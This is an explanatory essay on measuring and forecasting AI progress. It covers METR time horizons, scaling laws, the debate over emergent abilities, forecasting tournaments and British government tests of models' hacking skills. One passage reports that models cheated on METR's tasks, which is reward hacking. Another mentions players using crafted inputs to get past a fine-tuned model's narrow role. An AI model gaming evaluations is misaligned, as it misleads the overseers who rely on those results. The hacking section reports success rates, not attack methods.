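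Epoch estimates that the best score on the index rose by some 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Around that time, developers began to train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. It is harder to say how much improvement 15 points represents. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the drawback of combining so many benchmarks is that the index has no unit with any meaning outside it.

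### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measured models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people to complete. It assembled a set of tasks, 170 at first and 228 later, that range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Most involve software, and each comes with a program that marks the result. METR paid skilled engineers to try them, with a bonus for speed or success, and collected about four attempts per task. An attempt failed if the engineer gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours, according to a review on the blog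 emptysqua.re. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers needed 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the task length would be (20 × 40 × 80)^(1/3), or 40 minutes. METR could not get a usable time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used a value from an expert instead.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, with no limit on how long it takes. Finally METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

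log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a larger α, and β sets how fast its success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

t = 2^(α/β)

If the fit gives α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, the time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. According to the same curve, the model would complete 92% of four-minute tasks and 9% of 16-hour ones. Setting p = 0.8 makes the left side about 1.39, which gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

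A five-hour horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, though people often misread it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns that it is not the time an agent can work unattended, and METR ignores how long the model itself takes.

### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks, adding longer ones and removing some that were flawed, and recalculated everything. On the new set, METR (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later in November, at 320. The doubling time follows in two steps:

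log₂(320 / 60) ≈ 2.4 doublings

273 days / 2.4 ≈ 113 days per doubling

Both values predate March 2026, when METR corrected its figures for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. In the worst case for this example, only the later model's figure would fall, by the full 20%. Its horizon would then be 256 minutes and the doubling time about 130 days, still well under seven months.

Two models are weak evidence for a trend. Using all models since 2023, METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days on the new tasks and 165 on the old. Poleg, who charts METR's published results, gives about 188 days for the whole period since 2019. The estimates differ mainly in their starting dates, and later starts give shorter doubling times. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that growth was about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold after. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or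 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

Progress had not slowed by late 2026. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used far longer tasks than before. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

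| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its tasks between some of these readings, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the growth is far too large for the task changes to account for it.

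Progress may have sped up again at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its models' scores on well-specified tests were rising very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR credited most of this speedup to AI's help with research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range of uncertainty at 1.3 to 3 times. He also concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the old rate. The evidence for the faster rate depends on internal models, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October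 2026* (2026) discloses.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam offers two other explanations. One is that Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with its competitors. The other comes from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the gain. METR's public time horizons are inconclusive. The two Claude models of 2025 showed a doubling almost exactly every 3.6 months, though a trend fitted over several years could hide a recent acceleration.

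### How far to trust the curve

The growth might be an illusion if models had seen the tasks in training or if the tasks were faulty. METR's January revision, which replaced some of the tasks, partly tests this. If leaked or broken tasks had inflated the recent scores, replacing some of them should have lowered those scores. Instead, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, so growth looked steeper on the revised set. However, most of the old tasks remained, and the estimates for individual models are imprecise, since changing the tasks moved some of them by half.

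Models can also cheat on tasks, as METR found when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The spread between them is larger than the growth between the two Claude models of 2025.

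The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons while allowing for failed human attempts, small samples and guesswork about tasks nobody finished. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the usual difference between engineers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that scales all the horizons equally does not change their ratios. The check did not cover the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and make the measured growth differ from the true growth.

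Nguyen and Fithian found a subtler problem with METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. This holds fairly well in METR's data except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly harder for a model than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This weakens the claim of a sharp acceleration since 2023, because GPT-4 and several of its successors were moving through that range. It doesn't affect the growth from 60 to 320 minutes in 2025, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

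A 50% success rate seems very low to anyone who has to rely on the work. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% but only about 4 hours at 80%. The 80% horizon has grown just as steadily, however. In Naam's version of the chart, it starts at a few seconds in early 2020 and doubles roughly every six months. Results are also more consistent from one attempt to the next than the 50% figure suggests. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either solved a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt, where METR's curve would predict about 60%. Half of the tasks at a given length may be quite safe to hand over, but the user doesn't know which half.

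The most serious weakness was a lack of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 took people 16 hours or more, so estimates of a model's horizon beyond that point depended on a handful of results. METR published its chart in March 2025, and by the time it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it had reached the upper end of what its tasks could measure. The benchmark was designed to follow models for years but had lasted 14 months, not much longer than GLUE. The November tasks extend the range, but METR had to estimate the human times for the longest of them.

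### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

All this evidence comes from tasks that a program can score. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so METR's chart may track the kind of work in which models improve fastest. METR acknowledged in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that models that completed almost all very short tasks still could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant, and that it was unclear how the trend corresponded to real-world effects. METR also ran a trial in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced developers 19% slower, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*.

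METR has since tested the limits of its time-horizon measure. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied it to self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data than METR's own. For questions about videos, the time a person needs poorly predicted whether a model would succeed, so a time horizon means little there. For the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

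Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam draws the harshest conclusion. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on how often agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own researchers. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also found that this task length, known as the 80% horizon, grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

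Part of that gap comes from the clock. METR timed people with general skills, while an employee who knows the code already might do the same job up to ten times faster. An "hour" of OpenAI's work can thus be a good deal harder than one of METR's. The slow growth is more troubling for the premise, but it depends on the bar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimated success rates:

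| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve of METR's type to these numbers, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 130 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend. The same fit gives an 80% horizon that rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few to fit a curve to, and the 80% values lie far outside both bands, but the calculation shows how Naam and METR can both be right. Agents got much better at long tasks that they used to fail, but became hardly more dependable on short ones.

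Dependability matters more to most employers, which is one reason why use can lag behind ability. If an accountant has to check every figure an agent produces, an agent that is right 80% of the time may save her no time. Use has grown very quickly where work is easy to check. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. These researchers have strong reasons to try the product and don't pay for it, so their use is a poor guide to how quickly a hospital or a tax office will adopt agents. Slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence that the models have stopped improving. It is better evidence against treating METR's chart as a countdown to the replacement of office workers, an interpretation that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* attributes to many of the posts sharing it.

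### Speed or breadth

None of these measurements puts language models and earlier systems on the same scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists even for language models alone. A degree is the same size anywhere on the Celsius scale, but nobody can say whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as large a step as going from 20-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks. It makes even less sense to compare ImageNet's error, which halved every 16 months, with task length, which doubles every four months. Lewis's objection rules out the claim that AI in general is improving "exponentially", but not plainer observations, such as that no model could complete a five-hour programming task in 2023 and that several could in 2026.

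The first premise therefore fails if it means that language models learn any one skill faster than earlier systems did. AlphaZero learned its games in hours, and image classifiers overtook people within five years of the first ImageNet contest. Language models differ more clearly in the breadth of their progress. In the ImageNet contest, progress in naming an object carried over only partly to locating it in the same picture. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, about eleven weeks after its predecessor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on long professional assignments at less than a third of the cost, and 6.2 points higher on projects in consulting, finance and design. These are the seller's figures and the gains are modest, but a single model made them in many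 kinds of work at once.

Speed is only part of this difference. On software tasks that a program can grade, the length of the tasks language models can complete has doubled about every four months since 2024, and no earlier system sustained such growth across such a wide range of tasks. Work that depends on judgement shows no comparable trend, and the few results from 2026 are mostly failures.

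## Could the new abilities have been predicted?

A hospital that buys a program for reading scans knows that the next version will improve at reading scans. Language models improve at many kinds of work at once, so a buyer doesn't know which abilities the next version will improve. According to the second premise of the argument, the developer doesn't know either. But developers can predict very exactly how well a new language model will predict text.

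### The curve of total error

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is the loss, which developers calculate on text that the model has not seen. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, the measure on which OpenAI wants to base its limits, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of about 2.08. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed power laws:

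L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters and C is the training compute. The first formula applies when the model has plenty of text to learn from, and the second applies when the developer divides the compute optimally between model size and training length. The constants N_c and C_c depend on how the software cuts text into tokens and have no deeper meaning, so developers care about the exponents instead.

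Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the model's starting size. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, enough to lower a perplexity of 8 to about 6.4. Halving the loss through compute alone would require 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20 times as much, or roughly a million times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that with exponents this small, even large increases in compute may reduce loss only modestly.

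The laws are valuable because they are so regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. For example, a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one. A developer can therefore train some small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a far more expensive model before paying to train it.

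Part of the advice drawn from the first scaling laws was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They attributed the difference partly to the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower the rate gradually so that the model settles towards the end of training. Halfway through a long schedule, the loss is worse than it would be if the run had been planned to end there. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, which skewed their comparison between larger models and longer training.

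Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for the two:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the price of a finite model and the third the price of finite training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. To test the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues spent the same compute on Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The predicted losses are:

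Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, although, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many developers now deliberately exceed it because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A scaling law thus applies to one training method, and a better method can shift the curve.

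### Smooth averages and sudden skills

Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is less than 3% below Gopher's 1.99. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula predicts the change in loss, but not which new questions the model will answer correctly.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that a model's total error, or loss, is predictable while its particular abilities are not. They compared this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any single day. The loss is averaged over every kind of text, and three-digit sums make up a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from failing at them to doing them competently without a visible change in the loss curve.

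GPT-3's ability to add improved fairly abruptly with size. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Gopher's smaller versions scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, but the full model scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues also described a kind of surprise unrelated to model size. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text game, had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do. An ability can thus go unnoticed in a finished model until somebody happens to ask for it.

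A developer can therefore be fairly sure that a larger model is worth the investment without knowing what its release will lead to.

Later in 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and listed about two dozen. Some were techniques, such as asking a model to write out intermediate steps, which improved answers to mathematical word problems only in models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP.

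Specialists could misjudge what was coming, as they did with the Word in Context test, in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design was at fault and suggested a different kind of network. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with essentially the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

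Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, but that follows only if task scores are the only measure that can be extrapolated.

### Ten right tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attacked the argument at this point. They proposed that the models improve smoothly and that the scoring rule produces the jump. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

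probability of a right answer = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Probability that a token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

For the same models, the middle column falls steadily while the last column rises from near failure to near mastery. The tokens are not actually independent, since a mistake in carrying a digit also makes the next digit wrong, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the approximation reproduced the published curves fairly well.

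A short test exaggerates the effect. A model with a token accuracy of 0.50 gets a ten-token answer right about once in 1,024 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved gradually with model size instead of jumping. When they generated many more questions, even the small models did better than chance at getting the whole answer right. They then examined the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from many contributors. More than 92% of those cases involved one of two all-or-nothing metrics: an exact match with the right answer, or picking the right option in a multiple-choice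 question.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" showed that image networks can also be made to display "emergent" abilities if the metric is harsh enough. If emergence is only an effect of the metric, it isn't unique to language models, and earlier systems would have shown it too if anyone had scored them that way.

### What the choice of metric leaves open

Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* suggested that the paper might put the worry about unpredictable models "to bed". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

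One reason for doubt is that the harsh metric is often the right one. A computer program with one wrong token in ten probably won't run, and a telephone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person. In the table, raising token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the share of usable answers from about a third to nine in ten, which users will notice. Someone who tracked token accuracy in smaller models could have predicted this change, but only for a task they already had in mind and had correct answers for.

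It may be hard to predict when an ability will appear, even from a model's loss on the task. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were still at chance, but this did not let them predict at what size the scores would start to rise.

Some jumps also survive a change of metric. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored models on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, using the probability they gave to the right option and the Brier score, a squared error. On a question with four options, a model that gives each 25% has a Brier score of

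(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75

The models barely improved on this level until their loss on ordinary text fell below a certain threshold. Both metrics are continuous, so a cut-off in the scoring can't have caused the change.

Chance may also explain part of a jump in ability between two model sizes. A network starts training with random weights, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed in such random choices. When the models had to add longer numbers than they had seen in training, their results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even under a continuous metric. Frontier developers can seldom afford to train their largest model twice, so they might never learn whether a jump was partly due to luck in a particular training run.

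*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the metric used explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the network. The metric objection therefore defeats the claim that new abilities always appear suddenly. The second premise requires only that developers often fail to foresee new abilities, and the objection does not refute that.

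### From loss to test scores

Researchers have since tried to predict task scores directly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on such predictions and found that a simple linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that performance on some tasks falls as models grow, and on others falls before it rises, so it may be unclear even whether a larger model will do better or worse.

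Schaeffer's later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.35. It picks that option if it spreads the rest fairly evenly over the other three, but fails if it gives 0.45 to one of them. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting how the probability of each wrong answer changes with model size, and those probabilities fluctuate a good deal.

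Abilities are easier to predict under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size and design. A company can use this to plan the next model in a series, but outsiders can't use it to compare two companies' models, because each company chooses its own training text. Two models with equal perplexity could therefore have quite different skills, which complicates OpenAI's proposal to set limits mainly by perplexity.

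Later stages of training can add abilities without more pretraining, which makes prediction even harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the upper boundary of what models reach with a given amount of compute, and checks whether that boundary is stable over time. For safety, this is more useful than the average, because a regulator wants to know what the best-trained model of a given size might do. But a boundary estimated from today's models can't account for training methods that haven't been invented yet.

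### The contest on MATH

People can forecast without a formula, and several groups have recorded such forecasts before the results came in. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through the platform Hypermind, with prize money for accuracy. Two of the tests involved text and two involved images or video. The first results were:

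| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were within four points on both vision tests, but the results on both language tests fell outside the range they had given a 90% chance. Four benchmarks in one year can't prove that language models are harder to predict than vision systems, but the difference is what one would expect from the second premise. Progress fell short of the forecast only on the test of robustness, a safety property.

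Forecasters famously underestimated the best score on MATH, predicting 12.7%, but only because Google announced its model Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. Until then the best score was about 7%, so a day earlier the same prediction would have been too high. A yearly forecast of a benchmark record is therefore partly a guess about when a company will publish.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH record had reached 69.6% by the following summer. Steinhardt had entered the second round himself, and both results fell well within his expectations, with MATH slightly below his median and MMLU above it. Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, did about as well. The Hypermind group again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Steinhardt also checked his reasoning and found that he had expected larger models but had forgotten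 that they would also train on more data, a lesson Hoffmann and colleagues had published months before.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran a larger exercise between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and some "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI systems then achieved:

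| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024 the carbon-removal machines captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million.

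The four AI results are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they look, because they aren't independent. All of them depended on how quickly language models would improve, and two were in mathematics, so someone who misjudged that one trend would miss all four. Over all 38 questions in the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The institute explains that this was partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, so the algorithm's success doesn't show that extending trends would have predicted the Olympiad medal.

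People who answered the short-term questions correctly disagreed about the long-term danger. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and belief in any of the long-term risks, so a good record of predicting MATH scores is little reason to trust someone's forecast of catastrophe, or their dismissal of one.

### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of human-level AI have shifted considerably, and nobody can check them yet. AI Impacts, a research group, regularly surveys people who publish at the leading machine learning conferences. In 2022, their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. But when the 2023 survey asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which ought to follow fairly soon, the date was 2116. The change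 of wording moved the date by 69 years, about five times the 13-year shift after a year of rapid progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts about AI since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies had warned of. The experts' forecasts varied widely, with about half of the total variation coming from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

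The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that in spring 2026 the expert panel still put general AI at 2050, and superforecasters put it at 2047. Both dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since a system has to do better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an expert could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right about when general AI will arrive.

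Forecasters also sometimes move their dates later, as Metaculus users did in 2025 with their median date for general AI. Only the arrival of general AI can show whether the earlier or the later date was wrong.

### Better forecasts and new surprises

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, had asked 421 people around the start of the year to predict its outcome, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened:

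| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
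| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of the participants had an advantage, because OpenAI announced a strong new model, o3, while the survey was open. Most had come through the AI Digest's own newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. The group was inclined to expect fast progress, and it overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid automation published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, overestimated it by more. In the scenario, agents score 85% on the same test by the middle of 2025, but the best models had not reached that level by the end of the year.

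These misses show that AI does not always beat the forecast. The people who underestimated progress in 2021 and 2022 had little data on large language models and mostly expected modest improvements. By 2025 forecasters had a steep trend to extrapolate, and on several tests their extrapolations were about right. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmark results as well as those who expected it sooner, or very slightly better.

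But extending a trend works only while the trend holds. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had come third among the 421, published forecasts for the year. By early March, she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her prediction for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months she thought this prediction had also failed, though on a closer look the case was less clear.

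Forecasters' largest benchmark error of 2025 was in hacking, where they underestimated scores on Cybench. Some had assumed that the test would stay difficult. Others reasoned that companies would hesitate to publish high scores, which would suggest that their models were good at attacking computers. Britain's AI Security Institute was later surprised too, when a model succeeded at its hardest hacking test. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Many had argued that models could not invent truly new threats, which was probably right, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training.

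## Which abilities caused the most concern?

The evidence of danger is strongest for hacking, which is also the ability the forecasters misjudged most. Governments and developers have worried nearly as much about persuasion, help with biological weapons, and agents that take steps nobody authorised. A general text model acquires these abilities largely as a by-product of training for something useful, so a developer can't simply leave them out.

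### Breaking into computers

A model that learns to repair software also learns how software breaks. Its training text includes source code, bug reports and accounts of past attacks, and later training rewards it for writing programs that pass their tests. If it has access to a command line, it can try an attack, read the error message and try again. Security staff want the same skills so they can find weaknesses before criminals do.

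Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. In its simpler tests, called capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

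Each of these tasks tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, starting with initial reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

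Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two models with the same 45% chance of success would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so part of Mythos Preview's improvement may be luck. But models went from failing every expert-level task to completing most of them within a year, and luck can't explain that change.

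AISI also calculates time horizons for hacking, at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means the horizon would grow just under sixfold a year instead of just under threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether their results marked a new trend or a single jump.

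Leaving out any one model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger problem, because only six take people eight hours or more, AISI has few human timings for those six, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. By May 2026, AISI could show that hacking ability had grown very quickly, but it could no longer use its tasks to measure how far.

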